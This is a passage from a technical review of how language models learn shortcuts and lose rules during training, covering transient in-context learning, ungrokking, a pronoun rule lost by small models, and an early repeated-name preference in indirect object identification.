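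They then tested whether those heads were copying. They left the second *John* in place but replaced the information the heads would normally read from the first *John* with the information for *Mary*. The heads' contribution shifted away from *John* and towards *Mary* in all four models, and the stricter margin rose by 0.97 nats in the official 160-million-parameter model. This is good evidence that the heads pass on whichever name they read, and don't just happen to raise the wrong answer.

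Running this kind of experiment at one checkpoint shows that the shortcut contributes to wrong answers at that point. To show that the shortcut's growth caused a decline, a researcher would need to repeat the experiment at an earlier checkpoint. Removing the shortcut should improve the conflict margin more at the later checkpoint if the shortcut grew, and by about the same amount at both if only the rule weakened.

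## Early and late shortcuts, and why in-context learning can fade

There is good evidence that networks, including language models, tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. If a shortcut is a simple cue, one would expect a network to learn it early and then replace it with something better, which makes a decline late in training look unlikely. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, brings together findings that language models' predictions follow overall word frequencies very early in training, and that the models soon learn which words tend to follow each other. It also raises the possibility that the bias is really towards very frequent patterns, which tend to be simple.

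The objection holds for many shortcuts, but a cue can mislead a model on a task without being simple. Memorised answers are the best-studied example.

### Simple cues come first

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of the objection for a small network. Each input is a list of *d* entries, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ (exclusive-or, or XOR), so neither is informative alone and the network has to combine them. The third entry is a shortcut that, by itself, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

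At first, the weights for the cue and the rule both grow geometrically, but the cue starts with an advantage of roughly √*d*, or a hundredfold for inputs with 10,000 entries. Later, the cue also slows learning of the rule, because an example changes the weights less as the network becomes more confident of its correct label. Once the cue gives confident, correct answers on nearly all examples, training does little to strengthen the rule. The theorem covers a period long enough for the network to learn XOR if there were no cue. By the end of that period, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on agreement items and zero on conflict items.

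An untrained network would get about half of the conflict items right by guessing, so its score on them falls along with the training loss even though it had no rule to lose. To show that a model lost a rule, a researcher needs an earlier checkpoint that scored well above chance.

The theorem also requires conflict examples to become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept their share constant in simulations, the network relied too heavily on the cue, partly corrected this, and then learned the rule in some of its neurons. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, the rule grows at a rate of

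2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

which is 0.40 if the cue is wrong in 10 per cent of examples, 0.09 if it is wrong in 1 per cent, and 0.014 if it is wrong in 0.1 per cent. A more reliable shortcut can thus delay the rule for a very long time.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports the same order in a network that classifies coloured images of handwritten digits as low or high. The network quickly learned to use the colour, and only later came to rely mainly on the digit itself. Random noise in the images made it rely more on colour, and smaller training batches made it rely less on colour, so its reliance on a cue depends on how it is trained as well as on the cue.

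A theory based on compression helps to explain why the order can also run the other way. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a network to someone who has to write down all the training labels as briefly as possible, by stating a rule and then recording whatever the rule fails to predict:

total length = length of the rule + number of examples × remaining loss per example

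With few examples, a short and inaccurate rule gives the smallest total. For example, a more accurate rule that takes 10,000 more nats to state but saves 0.01 nats per example gives a smaller total only after a million examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this tradeoff predicts.

Under this argument, the longer rule can be the wrong one for the task. A table of memorised answers is far longer than an instruction to copy the answer from the prompt. If the table also predicts the training text slightly better, a model should learn to copy first and fill in the table later.

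### Three time patterns

In late acquisition, the model learns the shortcut only after it has learned the intended rule. Memorising a table of answers would fit this pattern, because the model needs to see each answer many times.

In late takeover, the model learns the shortcut early, and the shortcut later overrides the intended rule. This is consistent with simplicity bias, because the model still learns the shortcut first. The shortcut only has to persist while the model learns the rule. The cue did persist in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, although the rule remained dominant there. Li and Sreedhar's small model learned a pronoun rule and then lost it, which is probably a case of late takeover, because a general preference for *he* is simple enough to learn early.

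In the last pattern, the model repeatedly switches between the shortcut and the rule, perhaps because the two compete for limited capacity.

A single drop in score could reflect late acquisition, late takeover or a swing. Conflict and agreement margins from earlier checkpoints can help distinguish them. The pattern is late acquisition if the shortcut had almost no strength before the model learned the rule, and late takeover if it was already strong then and later became dominant again. Swings are visible only across a longer series of checkpoints, so a researcher who compares just two could mistake a swing for a permanent loss.

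### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-controlled example of a model losing a strategy while its loss falls. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of images and labels. The images were handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each. Every sequence contained eight labeled images, followed by a query image whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character, so the model could not succeed just by repeating the most common label.

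Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label of a matching image in the sequence (in-context learning) or memorise the label of every character (in-weights learning). Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence.

Singh and colleagues ran two tests to find out which strategy the model was using. In the test for in-context learning, the sequence contained two characters, randomly relabelled 0 and 1. Memorised labels do not help, so a model without in-context learning scores 50 per cent. In the test for in-weights learning, the characters kept their usual labels, but no other image in the sequence showed the query's character, so the model could not copy the label from the context.

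In-context accuracy rose and later fell, while accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly and training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had missed the decline because they stopped training at 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

The decline is surprising because copying was enough to solve the training task. Every training sequence contained a matching image, so the model did not need to memorise labels, and its accuracy on these sequences was already 100 per cent. But loss can still fall at perfect accuracy. For example, raising the probability of the right label from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the loss from 0.010 to 0.001 nats. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying is slightly imprecise because attention always gives some weight to the wrong images, whereas a memorised label does not depend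 on the other images. That small difference would be enough to favour memorising in the long run.

Wider models lost in-context learning more gradually, but adding layers did not consistently slow the decline. With the total number of image-label pairs fixed at 256,000, a model trained on 12,800 characters kept in-context learning longer than one trained on 1,600, probably because each character appeared less often and took longer to memorise. The decline also appeared when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with word vectors from a language model, and it came sooner, as one would expect from the smaller dataset.

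They also tested whether in-weights learning was the cause. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline for as long as they trained. In-context learning still faded when they applied the penalty only to the attention layers, but it declined less when they applied it only to the image encoder or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier research located memorised associations. Interfering with memorisation helped to preserve in-context learning, which is good evidence that the two compete.

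Fading requires something that the model can memorise. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) describes a training setup with new classes in every prompt. Over 200,000 batches of 2,048 prompts, the model would have to store about 410 million sets of classes, so it cannot memorise them.

### The strategy that takes over

Accuracy on the in-weights test rose so slowly that it was unclear what had replaced in-context learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, identified the replacement in a smaller model with two attention layers, given two image-label pairs before each query. The final strategy was a hybrid in which the model had memorised each character's label but could use this knowledge only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Otherwise, its accuracy was barely above chance.

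Suppose that in training character X always has label 24 and character Y always has label 25. With X as the query, the tests separate the strategies as follows:

| Test | Pairs in the prompt | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | X→0, Y→1 | 0 | guesses |
| Right label, wrong image | V→24, W→31 | guesses | 24 |
| Flipped labels | X→25, Y→24 | 25 | 24 |

Flipped labels are the most useful test because the two strategies give different answers on them. The model first gave the label from the prompt and later the memorised one. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it had both strategies to some degree, and the balance shifted gradually. This pattern is closer to late acquisition than to late takeover, although the hybrid began to develop before in-context learning peaked.

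The change was almost entirely in the first layer. Early on, its attention heads copied information about each image to the label that followed it. The second layer could then find an image that matched the query and copy the attached label. Later, the first-layer heads attended mainly to their own position, so the second layer matched the query directly with the query's label from training. When Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier checkpoints, the combined model reproduced the behaviour of each checkpoint after the initial plateau.

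The two strategies compete for the first layer but share the second, which helps in-context learning appear at all. When labels changed from prompt to prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the model learned very slowly. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a model that already used the hybrid strategy. The second layer of a model trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if taken from the middle of training. Once the hybrid was fully formed, further training on the original kind of data did not bring in-context learning back.

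Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning persist by changing the matching image. In the original data, it was a different drawing of the same character as the query. When they used exactly the same drawing, copying became as accurate as memorising, and in-context learning lasted. This also worked in the 12-layer model. The result strongly supports the idea that in-context learning had faded because it left slightly more loss than memorising.

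### Why the memorised answer wins

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain the switch by comparing the two strategies' errors as data accumulate. They analyse a model with one predictor that memorises labels and another that takes a weighted average of the labels in the prompt. The model learns which predictor to use for each input.

The in-weights predictor knows nothing about an input at first. If there are *C* possible labels and it has seen the input *N* times, its loss exceeds the minimum by about

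((C − 1)/2) × ln N / N

With ten labels, the loss from memory is 0.21 nats after the model has seen the input 100 times, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor can work on an input the model has never seen, but it always gives some weight to irrelevant labels in the prompt, because Chan and colleagues limit how sharply it can distinguish matches from mismatches. With eight labels in the prompt, one of them irrelevant, their illustrative settings imply a loss of at least 0.028 nats. In-context learning therefore has the lower loss until the model has seen the input a little over 1,000 times, and memory has the lower loss after that.

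This explains why in-context learning should fade sooner for common inputs. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data in which five common classes made up 90 per cent of the queries. In-context learning disappeared for the common classes first, so for a time the model classified those inputs from memory and the rest from the prompt. When noise made the inputs hard to memorise, in-context learning never faded.

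The theory is less successful where both strategies can solve the task perfectly. In one experiment, the only pair in the prompt was always relevant, and in-context learning survived millions of steps. Chan and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier finding that in-context learning fades even when it is enough to solve the task. In another experiment, which used character images and had one irrelevant pair out of two, in-context learning weakened but did not vanish. The difference makes sense if irrelevant pairs are what put copying at a disadvantage. But a third result does not fit, because with very noisy character images, the ordinary model lost in-context learning even though a model trained only to memorise never did better than one trained only to use the prompt.

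*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Each prompt contained pairs of numerical inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear formula, and the model had to predict the next output. The training formulas came from a fixed set of *M*. A general solution, ridge regression, estimates the formula from the pairs alone and works for formulas the model has never seen. A specialised solution assumes that the formula is one of the *M*, which makes it more accurate in training but worse on new formulas.

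With very few formulas, the models went straight to the specialised solution. With 16 to 128, they first approached the general solution and then moved away from it, so their loss on new formulas fell and then rose. With 362 or more, they reached the general solution and stayed there.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, in which the best solution after *n* examples is roughly the one with the lowest value of

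n × loss + c × ln n

where *c* measures the solution's complexity, something like the number of parameters it effectively uses. The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy counts for more as training goes on. Suppose the specialised solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity higher by 10. The general solution is better until *n* reaches about 117,000. If the difference in loss is only half as large, it is better until about 248,000. More formulas make the general solution nearly as accurate as the specialised one, and the specialised one more complex, so the switch should come later.

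The estimated complexity of their trained models rose with the number of formulas and overtook that of the general solution at about the number where fading began. Above 32 formulas it stopped rising, which they had not expected. A bigger problem is that the theory implies a more accurate solution always replaces a less accurate one eventually, but their models with many formulas showed no sign of switching. They leave this unresolved. The statistical result also describes ideal Bayesian inference, and researchers do not know exactly how far it applies to ordinary training.

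Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a similar trade-off to predict the outputs of transformers throughout training. With only three adjustable numbers, their formula closely matched the models on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. It also predicted that doubling the number of tasks would more than double the time before the switch, and they confirmed this. Natural text involves far more tasks than any of these experiments, so on either account a language model might take impractically long to switch, at least for rare tasks.

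Chan and colleagues think the model switches to memorising because its memory keeps improving, while Carroll and colleagues think it switches because extra complexity becomes easier to justify as data accumulate. These explanations are compatible, and both require the memorising solution to eventually predict the training data better. Both also treat the two strategies as alternatives, which Turnbull and Simon consider unnecessary in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026).

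Turnbull and Simon studied the same regression problem with kernel machines, which are simpler learners that do not develop new internal features and so cannot contain competing circuits. These still generalised first and memorised later. As the amount of data grew, their error on training formulas fell steadily, while their error on new formulas fell and then rose. This happens because the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one. A kernel machine first learns the average of the training formulas, then enough about their overall spread to handle new ones, and finally the finer details that identify each formula in the set. On this view, a model that generalises has not finished fitting its training data.

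If the later behaviour only completes the earlier one, there may be no separate shortcut to find and remove. Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorisation in transformers by removing the finer statistical details from a fixed number of training formulas, so their account probably applies beyond kernel machines. But it does not rule out competition in other settings. The image-label model changed its strategy when researchers replaced only its first layer, which is direct evidence that a component switched roles.

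### From image labels to natural text

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for the same change in models trained on ordinary English. They used checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, which learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The task was to tell whether a word was a noun or an adjective. A model can memorise that *dog* is usually a noun, or it can infer that *dog* is a noun from its position in "The dog is happy".

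Anand and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a word's part of speech from the models' internal vectors. They then tested it on sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position suggests a different part of speech from its usual one. As the models trained, the probe's answers shifted from following the position towards following the word itself. This is the change one would expect if memorised associations were replacing in-context learning.

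They also replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors that the model had never seen, so that position was the only clue. Accuracy rose sharply early in training and then fell to chance. They saw a similar decline in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, so the decline is not limited to models that fill in hidden words. In smaller experiments, L2 regularization did not prevent the decline, but resetting the word vectors every 1,000 steps did, because the model could then no longer rely on memorised information about each word.

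These results are weaker evidence of a harmful shortcut than the image-label experiments. The random vectors may have become harder to handle because real word vectors moved away from their random starting values during training, which would make the test less and less like normal input. The probe shows what information a classifier can extract from the model, but not how the model uses it. And "The happy is dog" is so unusual that a model could learn to favour the word over its position and still predict ordinary text almost as well. Anand and colleagues show that the balance between context and memory changes during training on natural language, but not that the change makes a model worse at a task people would want it to do.

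### Whether a memorised answer is a shortcut

In-weights learning doesn't fit the usual idea of a shortcut well. It develops slowly, can require thousands of separate associations, and is never wrong on the image-label training data. Someone who wanted the model to name handwritten characters would consider the memorised labels the right solution and a rising in-weights score an improvement.

But a shortcut need not be simple, and if the task is to follow whatever labels the prompt gives, relying on memorised labels is a shortcut. By that standard, the image-label experiments meet all four conditions of the claim. They meet the causal condition because weakening memorisation or removing the disadvantage of copying can prevent the decline.

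Chan and colleagues give an example closer to everyday use. They took Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on eight made-up facts, including that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they told it that each person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg and asked where that person lived. The model answered "Kjheergg" every time before the extra training, but for only four of the eight people afterwards. For two, including Kaitlyn, it gave the memorised city, and for the other two it produced a garbled name. For Kaitlyn, the log-probability of Kingston was 2.35 nats higher than that of Kjheergg.

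This was deliberate memorisation after pretraining, so it does not show that the same thing happens by itself during a normal run. It does show why the intended rule has to be specified. If Kaitlyn has just moved, the model should follow the prompt. If the prompt contains a false statement about a well-known fact, the memorised answer may be the better one, as Turnbull and Simon also note. A test that counts every departure from the prompt as an error would record a decline even though the model had become harder to mislead.

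## A pronoun rule that small models learn and then lose

A model can also lose a rule during ordinary pretraining, without anyone making it memorise something. Li and Sreedhar trained small transformers, each with 11.5 million weights, for 4,400 steps (about 288 million tokens). They trained some on the corpus from *TinyStories* (2023), a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. They trained the others on filtered web text.

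The rule is that *she* follows a girl's name. In the web run that Li and Sreedhar describe in the most detail, accuracy on conflict items such as "Sue cried because" reached 0.94 by step 925 and had fallen close to zero by step 3,500. At the end of the run, the model still correctly answered every agreement item, such as "Tom cried because". The loss curve showed nothing unusual.

Losing the pronoun rule would probably barely change the average training loss. If the 4,547 supporting word pairs that Li and Sreedhar counted in the web text cover the whole run, and the loss at each one rose by 3 nats, the average would rise by only about 0.00005 nats.

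They also varied the amount of training text: 1.5 tokens per weight, 5 tokens per weight, or the whole corpus (about 30 per weight for the stories and 40 for the web text). Models with less text trained on it repeatedly. They ran each combination of corpus and text amount with three random seeds. All nine runs on stories kept the rule, and none of the nine on web text did.

Results varied across the web runs, however. In two of them, accuracy never reached 80 per cent, so the model never learned the rule reliably. Under the criteria Li and Sreedhar had fixed in advance, only one run counted as "displaced", meaning that it learned the rule and ended at 60 per cent or below. The other six counted as "unstable" because their scores were still moving by at least 20 percentage points near the end. The clearest losses were in the three runs on the whole web corpus, which all peaked at perfect scores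 and ended with 0, 2 and 2 right answers out of 12.

The original test has only twelve items, which share a few sentence patterns, so a model can easily get several right or wrong together. Li and Sreedhar therefore wrote a second test of 864 items with new sentence patterns. Use of the rule rose and fell on that test too, so the result doesn't depend on the wording of the original twelve.

### Grokking, ungrokking and natural ungrokking

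Li and Sreedhar call this natural ungrokking. In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy by memorising its training examples, and only much later learns to handle new ones.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. The model learns the memorising circuit quickly and the general circuit more slowly, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, therefore favours the general circuit in the long run. But memorising needs larger weights with every extra training example, while the general circuit does not, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

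They therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough part of its data. They called this ungrokking and found it in small transformers that had learned to add numbers modulo 113. Test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero when the remaining dataset was below a certain size, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

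Natural ungrokking happens without anyone reducing the data. The resemblance is fairly loose in other ways too, because the pronoun rule appears early in training and gives way to a general preference for *he*, not to memorised examples. Varma and colleagues' explanation also depends on weight decay, which the web runs did not use.

Another related phenomenon is "anti-grokking", which Prakash and Martin (2026) report in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*. They trained small networks on unchanged data for far longer than usual. Test accuracy on handwritten digits peaked after about a million steps and fell to about 0.5 by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay reduced the drop. As in ungrokking, though, the networks trained repeatedly on a small set of examples, whereas the pronoun rule collapsed even in the runs with the most varied text.

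Weight decay is a possible confound in the pronoun study because the story runs used it and the web runs did not. The learning rates also differed. When Li and Sreedhar trained a model on stories with the web settings, it still ended at 93 per cent, so a lack of weight decay is not enough to make a model lose the rule. Weight decay might still preserve the rule on web text, much as a penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning in the image-label experiments. Training on web text with the story settings would test this.

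### Displacement or erasure

Li and Sreedhar distinguish two ways a model can lose the rule. In erasure, the model loses the whole construction and can no longer choose a suitable pronoun at all. In displacement, it keeps the construction, but a competing pattern, here the preference for *he*, overrides the rule. They argue for displacement, mainly because the model still gets the agreement items right.

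This rules out erasure in their sense, but it doesn't show that any of the rule is left. Li and Sreedhar also made a baseline that predicts each word from the one before it, using counts from the same web text. This baseline has no access to the name, yet it scored zero on the conflict items and 100 per cent on the agreement items, much like the collapsed models.

Their other main argument compares when the log-probability margin of *she* over *he* fell below zero with when accuracy collapsed. In the two web runs where this margin had been large enough to measure reliably, it fell below zero at steps 2,800 and 2,900, and accuracy collapsed at steps 2,800 and 3,000, respectively. Both changes came before the learning rate began its final decline at step 3,080, so that decline can't have caused them. But the close timing is weak evidence for displacement. An item counts as correct exactly when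 its own margin is positive, so the average margin and the accuracy on similar prompts should collapse at about the same time under either explanation.

The size of the margin is more informative. In the three runs on the whole web corpus, it peaked at between 1.1 and 1.9 nats and ended between −0.3 and −0.75. The share of *she* in the two pronouns' combined probability fell from roughly 75–87 per cent to 32–43 per cent. This is a real change, but much smaller than a drop in accuracy from 100 per cent to near zero.

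A later count by Li and Sreedhar helps to answer the earlier question of whether *he* is the better prediction after a girl's name in web text. They counted the first pronoun within 16 tokens of some girls' names that were not in the test. *She* was 1.7 times as common as *he*, which corresponds to a margin of about +0.5. The count covers all kinds of sentences, so it is only a rough guide to what should follow "Sue cried because". Still, it suggests that the models relied on the name too heavily at their peak and too little at the end, and therefore that the final preference for *he* is a shortcut and not just good prediction.

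The margin also shrank in the story runs. It peaked at between 14 and 22 nats, which is equivalent to odds of between about a million to one and five billion to one in favour of *she*. By the end, the odds were between 11 to one and 120 to one. Accuracy was 100 per cent at both points. No story could justify the peak odds, so much of this decline was probably a correction of extreme overconfidence. The same kind of correction may have started the decline on web text, where the rule's lead was much smaller.

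None of this shows whether the preference for *he* grew or the rule weakened. Li and Sreedhar had registered predictions about the direction of the change, but too few runs had usable measurements to score them. Their later analyses of the models' internal vectors suggest that the rule weakened. They tested whether a simple classifier could identify the name's gender from the vector at the position where the model predicts the pronoun. At the end of training, it was right 96 per cent of the time in the story runs but 56 per cent in the web runs, little better than guessing. If the rule were intact but overridden by a stronger preference for *he*, the classifier should still have identified the gender easily.

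*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a model seems to have kept information that it stopped using in its answers. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy at comparing two numbers rose to about 0.75 early in training and fell to 0.45 by the end. A classifier applied to the model's internal vectors did better than the model's own output, and the gap was wider at the end of training than in the middle.

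One result makes me doubt how well the web models ever knew the pronoun rule.

The classifier did almost as badly, at 50 to 64 per cent, while those models were still getting the conflict items right. It may have missed part of what they were using. But the models may also have favoured *she* after any name for a while, which would produce a high score on conflict items without the rule. Accuracy on the agreement items was still rising during the collapse, which fits that explanation, and the agreement margin at the peak would help to test it. A single attention head in the last layer also accounted for most of the story models' margin, whereas no head had a comparable role in the web models, even at their peak.

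### Reversing the evidence

Li and Sreedhar think what happens to a rule depends on its support frequency, which is how often examples of the rule appear in the training text. For the pronoun rule, they count each time *she* appears within 16 tokens of a feminine cue. This happens about once every 600 tokens in the stories.

To test the idea, they edited the stories and trained new models from scratch. They changed *she* to *he* after girls' names in a varying fraction of the supporting cases and kept everything else the same, including the number of tokens. With no changes, *she* outnumbered *he* after those names by 7.9 to 1, and the final margin averaged +3.68. When they changed 44 per cent of cases, the two pronouns were about equally common and the margin was +0.27. When they changed every case, the margin was −2.99 and all three runs lost the rule. They discarded the results for an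 intermediate fraction because two of its three runs had also lost an unrelated rule.

They repeated the experiment with the rule that *an* comes before a vowel sound, changing *an* to *a* at five different rates:

| Share of *an* changed to *a* | *An* per *a* before vowels | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 67% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
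| 100% | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy on the pronoun, negation and irregular-past tests stayed within 0.05 of its original level throughout. The models all trained on the same stories apart from the edits, so this comparison is the best evidence that the amount of support itself matters.

It is less useful as evidence about shortcuts, because the edits change which answer is the better prediction. Once two-thirds of the cases read "a apple", a model that prefers *a* is predicting its training text correctly. A perfect predictor that treated all such words alike would score zero as soon as *a* became more common than *an*. The trained models still scored 67 per cent just below that point and 49 per cent when *a* was twice as common, so they kept more of the rule than the edited text justified. In the web result, by contrast, the models seem to have abandoned a rule that the text still supported.

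### Adding evidence back

Li and Sreedhar also tried to save the rule on web text. They added documents in which *she* followed girls' names and *he* followed boys' names, and removed an equal amount of neutral text. They express each dose as a multiple of the support frequency in the stories:

| Dose | *She* per *he* after the added girls' names | Average final margin | Runs that kept the rule |
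|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | −0.52 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.01 | 37 | −0.30 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 358 | −0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 3,565 | +0.16 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | 10,691 | −0.28 | 0 of 3 |

In one run at dose 1, the model ended with 11 of 12 conflict items right, but it had also begun to fail the agreement items, apparently because it had learned to answer *she* largely regardless of the name.

The study's abstract describes this as adding support at up to 450 times the level that naturally sustains the rule. That figure compares ratios of *she* to *he* (3,565 against 7.9), but there was never more than three times as much supporting text per token as in the stories.

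The timing of the added documents did not explain the failure. When the dose was spread evenly over training, about a third of the documents arrived after step 2,800, when the models had already lost the rule. So Li and Sreedhar put all of dose 1 into the first 2,400 steps in one set of runs, and into the steps after 2,800 in another. No run in either set kept or regained the rule. One early-dose run scored 100 per cent while the documents were being added but lost the rule after the additions stopped.

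They conclude from these results that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore. But the two experiments differ in more than direction. The first changed the pronouns after the names used in the test. The second added evidence about other names, so that the models could not succeed by memorising the new sentences, and left the evidence about *Sue* in the web text unchanged. The models may have learned what follows the added names without generalising to the tested ones, which would not show that a lost rule is hard to restore. A closer comparison would change *he* to *she* after the tested girls' names in the web text.

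An earlier experiment suggests that larger models' use of pronouns remains easy to change late in training. Biderman and colleagues took checkpoints of several Pythia models and repeated the last 7 per cent of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. All the models became less likely to choose the pronoun that matched the stereotype for an occupation, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Replacing pronouns throughout the text is a far larger change than adding documents about a few names. It also directly reduced the competing preference for *he*, which Li and Sreedhar did not try. The most direct test of whether that preference causes the collapse would be to make *he* rarer elsewhere in the web text while keeping sentences about girls unchanged.

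### Pythia and OLMo

Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and fall in models that other people trained. They ran their pronoun test on checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. All six learned the rule early. The smallest Pythia models later lost it, and the 70-million-parameter model fell furthest, while their scores on agreement items stayed at or near 100 per cent. Pronoun scores did not collapse in the models with 410 million parameters or more.

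The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to the 11.5-million-weight models or their training text. The order by size was also predicted in advance, and the rank correlation between size and final outcome was 0.89. Two other predictions about these models failed, one by only 0.008.

Nobody has repeated the editing experiments on the small Pythia models, so it is unclear whether they lost the rule for the same reason as the web models. Van der Wal and colleagues linked falling test scores in every PolyPythias size below 410 million parameters to a mismatch between small internal vectors and the output layer, and this mismatch could also explain the loss of the rule. A model with the mismatch might well fall back on common words such as *he*. The loss would then be one symptom of a general limitation in small models, and support frequency would matter mainly by determining which rules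 are affected first.

Small models can lose other skills too, even when trained on simple stories. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, trained models of the same size on a corpus similar to TinyStories. Accuracy fell from 89 to 64 per cent on a test of adjective order and from 74 to 24 per cent on a test of where sentences end. The decline happened in every run. They traced the sentence-ending decline to the early layers but did not identify a competing cue, so neither decline has been linked to a shortcut.

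### How much support frequency explains

Support frequency is a plausible explanation, and it agrees with Chang, Tu and Bergen's finding that models are less likely to forget frequent tokens. But the main comparison can't establish it, because stories and web text also differ in vocabulary, sentence length, subject matter and much else. The *an* experiment avoids this problem, but only for one rule in one corpus.

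Li and Sreedhar also could not measure support properly in web text, where it matters most. Their counter recognises only single-token names, and it found no usable girls' names in the web vocabulary. Some of the ratios that decided their predictions about web text are based on as few as 5 cases.

Later counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ratio of *she* to *he* alone determines whether a model loses the rule. In the edited stories, *she* and *he* were about equally common after girls' names, and no run was classified as having lost the rule, although only one clearly kept it. In the web text, *she* was 1.7 times as common as *he* after a comparable set of names, yet the rule collapsed. The total amount of evidence may also matter, or the rest of the web text may strengthen the models' tendency to predict *he*.

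Chance also has some influence. One of the web runs with 5 tokens per weight ended at 77 per cent on the conflict items, just short of the 80 per cent that counted as survival. Two other runs with the same text and settings did not come as close.

Li and Sreedhar had also proposed a theory of which rules survive and which collapse, but it failed both of its tests. It predicted that rules with a higher ratio of support to competing evidence would end with higher accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.8 in the runs on the whole web corpus, but −0.5 for both smaller amounts of text. Each figure comes from only three or four rules, so none means much. The theory also predicted that the pronoun rule and a similar one for *himself* and *herself*, which the web models also failed to keep, would have the lowest ratios, but two rules that survived had lower ones.

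Of the 42 predictions they registered in total, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, a success rate of 65 per cent among those scored. Some of the passes were predictions of no effect, for example that a tiny dose of added evidence would not save the rule. Predictions about destroying rules passed more often than those about saving them. Few studies of training list their failed predictions alongside the successful ones, so readers can rarely calculate a success rate.

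A simpler count of word pairs fits the results better. By that count, the two gender rules are the only ones in either corpus with less supporting evidence than competing evidence. But Li and Sreedhar noticed this after seeing the results, so they have set aside 18 more trained runs, which they have not yet examined, to test it.

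## A temporary preference for the repeated name

The pronoun experiments show that models lose a rule, but not which internal mechanism takes over. On another simple task, choosing between two names, researchers have found and altered some of the parts of the model responsible for the wrong answer. This is the most direct causal evidence so far that a shortcut can lower a task score while loss falls, but the failure comes very early in training and usually goes away.

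*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task, called indirect object identification, in which a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model, gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated name on 99.3 per cent of prompts. Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads that find the names, rule out any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. A model that can copy names but can't yet rule any out is likely to favour *John*, because *John* appears twice.

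### The dip in accuracy

In Dahiya and Blondin's tests, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model at first chose the right name on about 50 per cent of prompts, as a model with no preference between the names would. That share fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly all prompts. The average log-probability margin rose from −0.75 at the low point (odds of about two to one for *John*) to +3.79 at the end of training (about 44 to one for *Mary*). Loss on the fixed text sample fell throughout the dip and the recovery, reaching 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.96 at step 3,000.

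The dip appeared in all nine of the PolyPythias runs checked, with low points between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent. It also appeared with different names and sentence patterns (34.2 per cent), and on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording the model got only one right. Larger models also dipped, to 29.3 per cent at 410 million parameters, 36.3 at 1 billion and 42.0 at 12 billion. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 43.7 per cent at an early checkpoint and 100 per cent at the end. The dip is therefore not confined to small models, whereas the collapse of the pronoun rule seems to be.

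The preference for the repeated name would have been hard to notice in ordinary use, because at the low point the 160-million-parameter model's most probable next word was a word other than the two names on 98.7 per cent of prompts.

### The heads that copy

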